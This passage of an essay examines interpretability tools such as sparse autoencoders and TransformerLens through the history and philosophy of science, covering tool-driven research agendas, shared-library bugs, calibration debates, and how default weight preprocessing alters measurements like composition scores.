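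The order of events also fits the prediction poorly. Anthropic's researchers published their toy models of superposition in 2022, a year before their main paper on SAEs, so the theory came before the tool. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces SAEs to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning that began in the 1990s, and those methods may have suggested the theory.

Gigerenzer's claim about acceptance has better support. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse encodings, with papers going back to at least 2018, yet the flurry of SAE papers followed Anthropic's results in 2023. Anthropic's reputation or better results could explain that timing just as well.

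A later paper, *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011), discusses "circular dynamics" between tools, theories and data. SAEs could easily produce this circularity. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that SAEs rely on the assumptions that features are linear and sparse. For example, a network might store the days of the week around a circle, and an SAE might return seven separate latents. A researcher who thinks of features as latents would then label the seven and might never ask whether the network arranges the days in a circle.

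### Cancer research in a package

Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, asked why so many American laboratories had taken up the same approach to cancer within a few years. From interviews and observation in laboratories, she concluded that they had adopted a "standardized" package, a theory and the techniques for testing it. The theory was that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The techniques were those of recombinant DNA, which let biologists cut, copy and read genes, including human ones. Biologists used the theory to choose which genes to manipulate and to interpret the results.

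Much of her account describes how the techniques became easy to use. By 1982 there was a manual of recipes, and companies sold the materials by mail. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for DNA sequencing, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything, and seven months later the student had sequenced about 1,000 bases. One team received so many requests for its oncogene probes, the pieces of DNA that biologists use to find a gene, that a technician worked full-time making and sending them.

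Fujimura called the problems that the package offered "doable". A problem was doable if researchers could investigate it with the available techniques, if their laboratory had the equipment and staff or could get them cheaply, and if the result would satisfy funders and other audiences. One researcher described the routine as identifying a protein, then cloning and sequencing its gene. The researcher added that there was always money for sequencing, though it might not solve the cancer problem.

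The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. NIH created the category only in 1983, so some of this growth may be older work under a new label. But other research did shrink. The director of the National Cancer Institute said in 1983 that chemotherapy had lost about 30% of its funding in six years, on scientific grounds. Fujimura thought other areas suffered simply because oncogene research expanded while the budget didn't.

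Interpretability has a similar package, with superposition as the theory and SAEs as the technique. Courses such as ARENA serve as the recipe book, and researchers can download pretrained dictionaries much as biologists could order probes. If Fujimura's account applies here, researchers should choose topics that suit the available code, dictionaries and tutorials. For instance, after somebody releases dictionaries for a model, the number of papers about it should grow more than the number about a similar model without dictionaries. The comparison is necessary because companies probably release dictionaries for models that people already want to study.

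Researchers have asked how a model's representations change during training, but have mostly answered with tools other than SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe list training dynamics among the characteristic interests of mechanistic interpretability, while *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* notes that researchers have made little use of SAEs to follow these changes. A downloaded dictionary usually describes one finished model, so using SAEs for this takes extra work. The gap looks like what the package account predicts, although researchers did ask the question.

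Tutorials may matter as much as code. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often start their coverage of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who starts there misses an earlier debate about probes. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers reported that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. Random baselines guard against attributing such results to training. A short reading list can therefore lead to artifacts as well as narrower questions.

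Fujimura called it an empirical question whether packages of theory and method matter as much in other bandwagons.

### Complaints from inside interpretability

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, co-wrote two of the sharper critiques from within the field. The earlier one, *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), reviewed more than 300 works and called the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". It recommended benchmarks, and tools that help engineers diagnose and fix faults. It also pointed out that some training methods make each weight specialize in particular tasks, which ought to make a network easier to read, but that nobody was developing those methods for interpretability. The popular libraries offer little help with that work, because they start from a trained model.

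The second is the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. It takes up Krishnan's 2020 argument that focusing on interpretability for the sake of fairness or safety "artificially constrains the solution space", because those problems may have solutions that don't involve interpretability. This is Kaplan's law applied to a whole field. The review also relays complaints that researchers leave out baselines from outside interpretability and judge their tools by their own standards.

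*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) blames incentives. It argues that the interpretability community gives researchers too little credit for showing that a method is useful in practice, and that it lacks the established benchmarks on which other machine-learning researchers have to show gains.

Saphra and Wiegreffe focus more on people and vocabulary. They describe how "mechanistic" first referred to causal mechanisms, then to any study of a model's internals, then to the work of one community, and finally to all interpretability. They attribute the last step partly to money and enthusiasm: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities linked to effective altruism had given out millions in grants.

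Their history makes the predictions above harder to test. If "mechanistic" could change meaning without a tool causing it, so could "feature". Many NLP researchers also adopted the new label for work that was already similar, so counting papers by keyword would exaggerate how far the field had moved.

### Concentration and harmful narrowing

One objection to this view is that every productive science concentrates on what it can measure. Thomas Kuhn called work within an accepted framework "normal science", and Fujimura herself equates doable problems with it. Standard tools also open up questions. For example, experiments that required sorting pieces of DNA by size became common only after biologists had standard equipment for electrophoresis, the technique that does this.

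Gigerenzer agrees that a theory isn't bad just because it came from a tool. Adolphe Quetelet took the curve that astronomers used for errors of observation and applied it to differences between people. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann then reasoned that gas molecules might behave like Quetelet's people, unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. This reasoning helped to found statistical mechanics. So even if most interpretability papers used SAEs, that alone wouldn't show harm.

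Kaplan saw nothing wrong with pushing one technique as far as it would go. He objected only when other techniques were, as a result, "denied the name of science". His view seems right but incomplete, because a field can tolerate other methods and still judge them by a standard that suits its favorite. McKnight, Johns and colleagues (2010) make a related complaint about the social sciences in *The pitfalls of a tool-based science*. They think reviewers judge work by whether it follows routine methods, although the purpose of research is to reduce uncertainty.

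These points suggest that concentrating on a favorite tool is healthy as long as researchers test it on problems they could state without it, let other methods compete, and move their effort when another method wins. It becomes harmful narrowing if the first or last of these conditions fails.

Gigerenzer's criticism of research on human judgment shows how a tool can supply its own test. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that 85% of a city's cabs were green and 15% blue, and that a witness who is right 80% of the time had identified the cab in an accident as blue. They calculated the chance that it really was blue as

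$$\frac{0.15\times0.80}{0.15\times0.80+0.85\times0.20}\approx 0.41$$

Tversky and Kahneman called the median answer, 0.80, an error. Gigerenzer objected that the share of cabs in the city isn't the only defensible starting point. If the starting odds are even, Bayes' rule gives 0.80. In his view, psychologists who treated one statistical answer as the correct one kept asking why people reason badly, when they could have asked how people understood the problem. Tversky and Kahneman stood by their answer.

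For an SAE, reconstruction error is a test of this kind, because training minimizes it directly. Detecting harmful requests is a better test, because anyone can state the problem without mentioning SAEs and a simple probe can compete. Such comparisons still need care. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, finds that the reported usefulness of SAEs depends partly on the experimental pipeline, and that some comparisons still lack matched evaluations. It also matters how researchers respond to a fair comparison. Some have recently returned to individual neurons, which may be a sign that researchers do change methods in response to results.

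The criterion can't settle every case at the time. In the 1980s the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center shifted from immunology to molecular biology, and its new head replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists. Both fields have since led to important cancer drugs.

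## The view that shared tools make errors easier to find

Defenders of shared tools point out that the alternative is usually private tools, which also contain errors, as Geoffrey Chang's crystallography program did. If hundreds of laboratories had used his program, one would probably have tested it on a protein whose structure was already known. Anyone can read the code of a shared library, and its users have a reason to look for errors because their own results depend on it. When someone fixes an error, everyone who updates the library gets the fix.

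How well this works depends on the fault. Suppose each of $n$ users has a chance $p$ of noticing it, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{someone notices})=1-(1-p)^n$$

A commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on TransformerLens. If each has one user, and each user has a 1% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices is over 99%. But few people look for a mistake when their results come out well. If a fault produces believable numbers and each user's chance of noticing it is only 0.01%, 500 users together have a chance of about 5%. The AFNI bug that made fMRI results look too significant was probably of this kind, as it survived for 15 years in a public package.

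### Why Nanda wrote TransformerLens

Neel Nanda's reasons for writing the library had little to do with catching errors. In its early documentation, he said he wanted to keep the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research would feel like play. There was plenty of good public software for running and training models, but very little for looking inside them. He also wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to join the field, since many of its open problems needed only a small model. He credited Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, who built Garcon, with showing him how much good infrastructure helps exploratory research.

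Short feedback loops can help researchers catch errors. A researcher who suspects that a result is a fluke will rerun it on twenty more prompts if that takes a minute, but may not bother if it takes a week. But the same speed also makes it easy to try twenty analyses and report the best one.

More people can also check a claim when checking takes less work. *SAEBench* lets anyone run a new dictionary through the same tests as other dictionaries, so readers don't have to rely on tests that its inventors picked. Free dictionaries make checking easier too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The team behind the release had already made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but other people can use its dictionaries to keep testing what SAEs can do.

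Outsiders can also compare dictionaries from different teams. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists Google DeepMind's dictionaries from 2024 next to three later releases for the same small model. If one of DeepMind's SAEs has a latent for legal language, a student can look for one in David Chanin's SAEs in an afternoon. When only the original team has the dictionary, readers have to trust the team's examples.

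### Faults that users found

The public record of TransformerLens includes many small cases of users finding and fixing faults. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists a report that BLOOM models produced "weird outputs" when the library reused stored computations for earlier tokens. The user who reported the problem also wrote the fix, and according to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9.0 made it available to everyone.

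Other faults are harder to see. Gemma 2 alternates between local attention layers, which attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and global ones, which attend further back. A user reported that TransformerLens might have the two in the wrong order, and the report was still open about three months later. This mistake wouldn't change the output on the short prompts that most experiments use, so hardly anyone could have noticed it from their results.

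Even TransformerLens's version of GPT-2, the model beginners usually start with, needed a correction. A changelog on Safety CLI lists a change by Joel Burget to make it match the original implementation "exactly". The change came out in the same release as support for Gemma 2, a 2024 model, when people had been using TransformerLens for about two years. The difference may have been tiny, but the library's users took a while to remove it, though many of them knew GPT-2 well.

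Another case involves an even more widely shared tool, the Transformers library from the company HuggingFace, which contains the standard code for most open models. In version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of in a container with the activations as its first item. Before the update, code that took the first item got the activations for every prompt in a batch. Afterward, the same code could get them for the first prompt only, often without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

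Dumas's package nnterp caught the problem on the first day. Whenever someone loads a model, the package runs checks, such as whether the activations have the expected shape and whether interventions change the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs. The episode could support either side of the argument, since a shared library spread the fault in a single update and shared tests found it. The tests worked because someone had specified in advance what a correct output looks like.

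TransformerLens now has a similar check, with tests in version 3.0 that compare its outputs with HuggingFace's. Larson admits that under the old design, any difference between the library's rebuilt model and HuggingFace's was "a latent source of bugs". But someone has to maintain such tests. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide, the acceptance tests for the old loading method are switched off because of a technical problem, so changes to that method are "essentially untested" at that level. Existing projects can still use the old method. And although everyone who updates the library gets its repairs, updating doesn't correct the papers they have already published.

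### The experimenter's regress

In most of these cases, people could recognize a fault because they knew the right answer. TransformerLens is supposed to compute what the original model computes, and anyone can run the original to check. But there is no list of a model's true features to compare with an SAE's latents. It is unclear whether researchers can validate an instrument when they don't already know what it should find.

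In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that experiments alone can't settle which instruments are good. He called the problem the experimenter's regress. Researchers judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but when nobody knows the correct result, they can only judge a result by whether it came from a good instrument.

Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built large aluminum cylinders that a passing wave was supposed to set vibrating. He reported signals that appeared in two detectors at once, but six other experiments found nothing. To decide which detectors worked, physicists needed to know whether strong waves were passing through the Earth, and to find that out, they needed a detector they could trust.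 Collins concluded that they settled the question through negotiation influenced by their careers, interests and plans for future work.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, disagrees in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics*. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by sending in pulses of known energy as surrogates for gravitational waves, and the detectors registered the pulses. Weber couldn't detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they analyzed their data with his method.

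Weber replied that real waves might produce longer pulses than expected, which his method would be better at finding. The critics ran his method on their own data and also searched specifically for long pulses, but still found nothing. They had exchanged data and analysis programs to check one another's results, much as defenders of shared tools would recommend. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. According to Nautilus, physicists agreed by 1975 that he hadn't substantiated his claim. They first detected gravitational waves directly in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

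In *Paper 3*, a short note on this work, Collins answers that calibration needn't have ended the dispute, because people can always argue about whether a surrogate pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test. Collins also rejects two claims that he thinks Franklin attributes to him: that the critics were irrational and that nobody can ever replicate an experiment.

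Franklin grants part of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the gravitational-wave case atypical and says that in most experiments the surrogate signal is clearly adequate. Physicists can check a new spectrometer, for instance, by seeing whether it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. Both men accept that calibration is only as good as the surrogate's resemblance to the real signal. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, because the critics turned the doubt about resemblance into a specific question and tested whether the pulses might be longer, though Collins is right that someone could always have raised another doubt.

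Researchers may also adjust an instrument until it shows what they expect. When the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo looked for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, his apparatus at first gave charges of every size, which fitted no theory he was willing to consider. He moved two metal plates further apart, got only whole-number charges, and decided that the apparatus now worked. The sociologist Andrew Pickering took this as an example of scientists fitting apparatus and theory to each other. Franklin replied that Morpurgo had good reason to distrust the first results, because experiments since Robert Millikan's in the early 1900s had shown that charge comes in fixed units.

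Interpretability researchers make similar adjustments when they retrain an SAE with different settings until its latents look meaningful. But they have no equivalent of Millikan's experiments that would show how meaningful the latents should look, so Pickering's description is harder to dismiss in their case.

### Agreement between microscopes

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking described another way to check for artifacts. Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. He put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. Then he treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed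 them with a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures, and within five minutes of examining the pictures Skaer knew he had been wrong.

One microscope records how electrons pass through the specimen, and the other records light the stain emits. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes repeatedly produced the same false pattern. His argument didn't require anyone to know what the dots were, or even to have the right theory of the instrument. He described how people kept trusting one microscope's pictures of molecules after physicists reversed their explanation of how it made them.

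His other main reason for trusting microscopes was that people can intervene in what they see through them. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell and sees it leave the needle there has more reason to believe that part exists than someone who only looks. Franklin broadly agrees but cites an objection by Margaret Morrison. Physicists used particle beams as though they were beams of quarks at a time when they didn't believe in quarks, so being able to use something doesn't by itself establish that it exists.

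Hacking said that agreement between methods gives excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. Agreement rules out only faults that the methods don't share. Skaer used two microscopes to look at slices prepared in the same way, so the match showed that the electron microscope hadn't created the dots. The match was weaker evidence against damage from slicing. The mesosome pictures shared a weakness of this kind.

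### When two interpretability methods are independent

By Hacking's standard, two methods that analyze a network's activations are probably never independent, since they start from the same numbers. This matters less than it would in microscopy. An electron micrograph is an indirect record of a cell, whereas activations are the numbers the network itself computes, provided the library has loaded the model correctly. The doubts are mostly about what researchers do with these numbers afterwards. Methods are therefore usefully independent if they make different assumptions and use different data.

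Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights fail this test. They learn from the same activations on the same texts and minimize the same loss, so if both contain a latent for French, the researcher learns only that the latent didn't depend on the random start. Comparing an SAE with a linear probe would be better, because the probe learns from labeled examples of French and isn't trained to favor sparse latents. But if all the French text in the dataset came from parliamentary debates, both methods might find a direction for parliamentary language. Both also look for single directions, so their agreement can't show whether the model represents French in some other way.

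Unlike an SAE, patching measures the effect on the model's output. But if a researcher takes a direction from an SAE and patches along it, the experiment tests only that direction and can't show whether the SAE missed a better one. If both steps use the same preprocessing, a mistake in how the library rescales activations could also affect both the SAE and the patch.

The access libraries TransformerLens and nnsight have become less independent of each other. TransformerLens used to rebuild models while nnsight ran the originals, so agreement between them meant that two separately written versions of a model gave the same numbers. TransformerLens 3.0 runs HuggingFace's code, as nnsight usually does, so both will now repeat any mistake in that code. Such mistakes are possible because HuggingFace's version of a model is often a translation of the developer's own. The new design is still probably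 an improvement, because rebuilding hundreds of models by hand produced more errors than comparing the two libraries was likely to catch, but agreement between them is now weaker evidence that a result is correct.

### Networks made for testing

Interpretability researchers can control their experiments in ways Weber couldn't. He couldn't switch off gravitational waves or produce a known one on demand, and other laboratories had to visit his to examine his exact apparatus. A neural network is stored as a file, so two teams can study identical copies, and an experiment that damages one copy leaves the others unchanged. Researchers can also randomize one copy and use it for comparison, as Méloux and colleagues did with BERT.

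Researchers can also test a method on a network whose contents they know because they built it. With Elhage and colleagues' toy models, for example, anyone can check whether a method finds the five features that the researchers chose. Hacking made a similar argument about the metal grids in Skaer's experiment. Manufacturers draw a lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Because people made the letters, nobody can seriously doubt that they are there when a microscope shows them.

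Collins's objection applies to these networks too. An SAE may do very well on a toy network because both are built on the assumption that features are sparse directions. That result would be a poor guide to how well the SAE works on a large language model that stores some of its knowledge differently. Researchers can make the test more realistic by planting a known signal in a real model, much as the physicists sent pulses into their actual detectors, but the planted signal may still be simpler than anything the model learned in training.

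Calibration can also miss a blind spot if the test signal is the kind the instrument was built to detect. Franklin retells an example from particle physics that the historian Peter Galison found. The designers of one experiment set its trigger to record only collisions that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The experiment would have performed well on any test with muons. But the weak neutral currents that physicists later wanted to find don't produce muons, so the team had to change the trigger before it could look for them. An SAE that recovers every planted direction could likewise miss a feature that isn't a direction.

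Collins himself accepted that some instruments escape the regress. He followed the physicist Harrison, who struggled to build a type of laser even though he had built one before and knew the experts. People could always tell whether a finished laser worked, because a working one could vaporize concrete. Researchers can test some interpretability methods in a similar way. If a developer trains several models to give bad advice on one subject, and other researchers use a method to pick them out from among normal models, everyone can count how many they got right without first agreeing on what a feature is.

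## Do the defaults of a shared library change the results?

For most of its history, TransformerLens changed a model's weights by default when loading it. Its old loader, HookedTransformer, rewrote them in four ways that simplify analysis without changing the model's predictions, so people could use the library for years without noticing. Anyone can easily test whether this preprocessing creates artifacts by loading the same model with and without it. If a result differs between the two, it depends partly on the library.

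### What the old loader did

The loader began with LayerNorm. Let $n$ be the residual stream $x$ after LayerNorm has centered and scaled it, and let $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold the learned multipliers and shifts that LayerNorm then applies. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, which comes to

$$\big(n\,\text{diag}(\gamma)+\beta\big)W+b=n\,W'+b',\qquad W'=\text{diag}(\gamma)W,\quad b'=b+\beta W$$

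The loader stored $W'$ and $b'$ and discarded $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This is called folding, and it doesn't change the layer's output. Because the entries of $n$ sum to zero, the loader could also subtract the mean from each column of $W'$ without changing $nW'$. The division by the standard deviation has to stay because no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

The second step centered the writing weights, meaning those that add something to the residual stream. Every layer that reads the stream starts by subtracting its mean, so adding the same number to all its entries has no effect:

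$$(x+c\mathbf{1})-\text{mean}(x+c\mathbf{1})=x-\text{mean}(x)$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from its input, so the loader removed the mean from every vector that a component can write. In GPT-2, this takes away one of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, which the model never used. In *Further comments*, the library's notes on these steps, the developer wrote that they had "no idea" why removing it would be useful. The argument for removing the mean fails for models such as Llama, which use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* tells users to switch off the centering when they fold RMSNorm.

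Then the loader centered the unembedding, the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits, so that the logits average zero. If $m$ is their old mean, the probabilities stay the same because $m$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_t-m}}{\sum_s e^{z_s-m}}=\frac{e^{-m}e^{z_t}}{e^{-m}\sum_s e^{z_s}}=p_t$$

The last step concerned attention heads. In many models, a head adds a bias $b_V$ to what it reads from each token before mixing the tokens together. Writing $n_j$ for the normalized stream of token $j$ and splitting $W_{OV}$ into its two factors, $W_V$ and $W_O$, the head's output is

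$$\sum_j a_{i,j}\,(n_jW_V+b_V)W_O=\sum_j a_{i,j}\,n_jW_VW_O+b_VW_O$$

because the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ sum to one. The term $b_VW_O$ is the same for every token of every prompt, so the loader moved it out of the head and into a bias that the whole layer shares.

### What the rewriting changes

Suppose a component adds logits of 2, 3 and 4 to the three tokens of a tiny vocabulary. Centering subtracts their mean of 3, so the contributions become −1, 0 and 1. If nothing else contributes, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67% either way, and the third token's logit is still 2 higher than the first's. But the component's contribution to the first token changes from +2 to −1. Two researchers could both read their numbers correctly and still disagree about whether the component promotes or suppresses that token.

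The centered numbers look more sensible here, because the component lowers the first token's probability from a third to 9%. They can mislead as well, though. Suppose the rest of the model gives the first token 90%, the second 10% and the third almost nothing. The component now raises the second token to about 23%, although its centered credit is zero. If $\delta_t$ is what the component adds to token $t$ and $p_t$ is the token's probability beforehand, the token gains only if

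$$e^{\delta_t}>\sum_s p_s\,e^{\delta_s}$$

So whether a component promotes a token depends on what the other components are doing, and neither set of logits shows that by itself.

For a model like GPT-2, the four steps have these effects:

| Quantity | After the old default preprocessing |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Same |
| Difference between two logits | Same |
| A single logit | Shifts, by the same amount for every token |
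| Attention weights | Same |
| Neuron activations | Same |
| Residual stream | Loses its mean |
| Output of one attention head | Loses its mean and a constant |
| Weights, and many scores computed from them | Different |

The constant that a head loses in preprocessing can change both the head's measured contribution and the result of ablating it. Suppose a head adds 5 to the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", and 2 of that comes from $b_V$. After preprocessing, the head's measured contribution is only 3. Zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, removes all 5 with the original weights but only 3 with the preprocessed weights, so the two ablated models make different predictions. Patching in the head's output from another prompt avoids the problem, because the constant is the same in both runs.

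Direct logit attribution, which credits each component with its share of the logits, also treats the scale of the final normalization as fixed. *Further comments* recommends this in most cases but suggests more care with a circuit that makes up a good fraction of the residual stream's size. *Transformers don't need LayerNorm at inference time* compares this attribution with a direct measurement that recalculates the scale after removing a component. The two are equivalent in models without LayerNorm, but in ordinary models a component can also affect the logits by changing the scale, which attribution with a fixed scale misses.

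### Claims that survive rewriting

These examples suggest a rule. If two files of weights compute the same function, a claim about that function must be true of both or of neither. So let $\theta$ be the weights, $T$ a rewriting that preserves every output probability, and $m$ a measurement. If

$$m(T\theta)\neq m(\theta)$$

then $m$ depends on how somebody happened to write the model down, and a claim about what the model computes shouldn't rest on $m$ alone. The gap between two tokens passes this test for the old defaults, and the credit for a single token fails it.

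Some researchers rank a model's components by gradient, which is how quickly the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose each component multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$. Dividing $A$ by 10 and multiplying $B$ by 10 leaves the product $BA$ unchanged but makes the gradient for $A$ ten times larger. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that rescaling components this way can produce any ranking.

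Requiring a claim to survive every possible rewriting would be too strict. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer representations of models with the same behavior are related by an invertible affine map. Such a map can stretch the space, so it needn't preserve lengths or angles, and a researcher who insisted on full invariance couldn't rely on either. Some rewritings are also rather artificial. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the residual stream by a different factor at every depth, which preserves the function but requires an extra multiplier that ordinary transformers don't have.

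A reasonable minimum is that claims should hold under the rewritings people use in practice, including those outside TransformerLens. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) gives the example of QuaRot, a method for compressing models that rotates the residual stream and absorbs the rotation into the neighboring weights. The rotation preserves the sum of squares of the stream's entries but changes the value of individual entries, such as the 300th.

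### Two wiring diagrams of GPT-2

The best measurement of what the defaults change comes from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They wanted to find out from the weights alone which attention heads pass information to which later heads. The usual measure is the composition score. If the earlier head writes through a matrix $W_1$ and the later head reads through $W_2$, the score is

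$$\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures only how far the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions the other reads from.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A later head can use what it reads from an earlier one in its queries, keys or values. The team drew the 20 strongest connections of each kind, 60 in all, once with the original weights and once with preprocessed weights. With the Projection Kernel, 57 of the 60 connections were the same in both diagrams. With the composition score, only 16 were the same (1 of 20 for queries, 4 for keys and 11 for values), and the preprocessed diagram showed query and key connections between distant layers that the original one didn't.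 A researcher using the composition score could therefore have reported these long-range connections in GPT-2 or found none, depending on how the library had loaded the model.

The preprocessing probably improved the result. LayerNorm multiplies each entry of the stream by $\gamma$ before the later head reads it. The original matrices leave out this multiplication, so their product isn't the map that the information goes through. Folding includes it. The original split between $\gamma$ and $W$ is also arbitrary. Halving an entry of $\gamma$ and doubling the matching row of $W$ would change the composition scores computed from the original weights, but not what the model computes. Folding gives the same $W'$ in both cases. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the original weights for their main comparison of the two measures, which may have put the composition score at a disadvantage.

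Readers of a composition score need to know which weights it was computed from. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended the score to every pair of components in seven models, using folded and centered weights, and found that between 70% and 89% of head pairs are aligned either much more or much less than chance would predict. That figure might well be different on the original weights. Wang also grouped one model's heads into communities and disabled one community, which destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt. This result depends much less on how the weights are written, although the exact percentage could shift if the ablation treats constants differently.

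The same preprocessing has spread from paper to paper. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) called it standard in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. Their main finding, that only 1–5% of neurons have a close counterpart in the other models, comes from neuron activations, so the preprocessing can't have caused it. They also reported that the neurons with counterparts tend to have large weights and strongly negative input biases. Folding changes both, so these statistics may look somewhat different on the original weights. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) and *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also disclose the same steps, in very similar words.

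### Rounding

The algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and multiplies 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7. If it starts with 1.2 × 1.3, it rounds 1.56 to 1.6 and ends up with 2.7. If it starts with 1.3 × 1.7, as folding does, it rounds 2.21 to 2.2 and ends up with 2.6. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two to three significant digits.

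Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, ran into this while preparing a GPT-2-sized model for formal proofs. Somani gradually replaced the model's 25 LayerNorms with fixed multiplications and shifts during training, then folded these into the neighboring weights. The folded model at first seemed to differ a lot from the unfolded one, but the comparison had used bfloat16, in which the two versions round differently. When Somani repeated the folding in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the models in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was 0.000066, and the two models always agreed on the most likely token.

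In half precision, rounding gives TransformerLens' version of Mixtral a logit error of about 0.002. This changes the odds between two tokens by only about 0.2%, so few published findings could depend on it. The rounding matters more to a researcher who studies which sub-network handles which tokens, because Mixtral makes an all-or-nothing choice of sub-networks for each token, and a small difference can change that choice. TransformerLens' developers suggest either skipping the preprocessing or using a more precise number format.

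### Sparse autoencoders and the first token

An SAE learns from activations, so one might expect it to fail if somebody trains it under one convention and uses it under the other. Folding LayerNorm doesn't change the residual stream, but centering the writing weights removes its mean. Take an SAE trained on the original stream and give it the centered one. If $m$ is the mean of $x$ and $w_i$ is the row of $W_e$ that belongs to latent $i$, the input to that latent's ReLU changes from

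$$w_i\cdot(x-b_d)+b_i\quad\text{to}\quad w_i\cdot(x-b_d)+b_i-m\sum_k w_{ik}$$

The change is small if the stream's mean is close to zero or the weights in the row sum to nearly zero. Otherwise, latents can switch on or off when they shouldn't. If the SAE was instead trained on centered activations, every training activation had a mean of zero, so its response to a nonzero mean depends partly on its random starting weights.

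No published experiment seems to have isolated this effect, so we don't know how often SAEs fail for this reason. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that users usually turn off the centering of writing weights, so its developers evidently think the choice matters. It also reports that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16. A mismatch in centering would be easy to miss, because SAELens accepts activations from any source with the right shape, and centering doesn't change the shape.

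The closest evidence comes from moving SAEs between models. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs trained on the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also worked on the chat versions of those models, and vice versa. They didn't transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B. If an SAE still works after the model is trained further, it probably still works after a small mean is removed. But the SAEs failed on unusually large or small activations, such as those on the start-of-sequence token, a marker that some models expect before the text. These activations made up less than 1% of the total, but the errors they caused spread so far that the researchers had to exclude them from much of their analysis.

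TransformerLens adds a start-of-sequence token to each prompt by default, so the Eiffel Tower prompt that has ten tokens in nnsight has eleven in TransformerLens. If an SAE is trained with this token and tested without it, or the reverse, the first activation is different, and later activations can differ too because later tokens can attend to the first. In October 2025, SAELens' developers corrected tutorial notebooks that had read the setting for this token from the wrong place, according to the library's release notes.

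Another loading problem came up in a similar way. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes a version of GPT-2 trained to work without LayerNorm, and a commenter posted code for opening it in TransformerLens. The code had to reset a constant called epsilon manually because the library overwrote it and so restored the normalization that the training had removed.

No published finding seems to have been withdrawn or corrected because of a loading default or a start-of-sequence token. The silent bugs that Dumas described after the update to HuggingFace's library come closest, but he didn't name any affected papers. The lack of corrections is only moderately reassuring, because researchers rarely rerun old experiments under a second convention, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found a large effect when they did.

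### The new defaults

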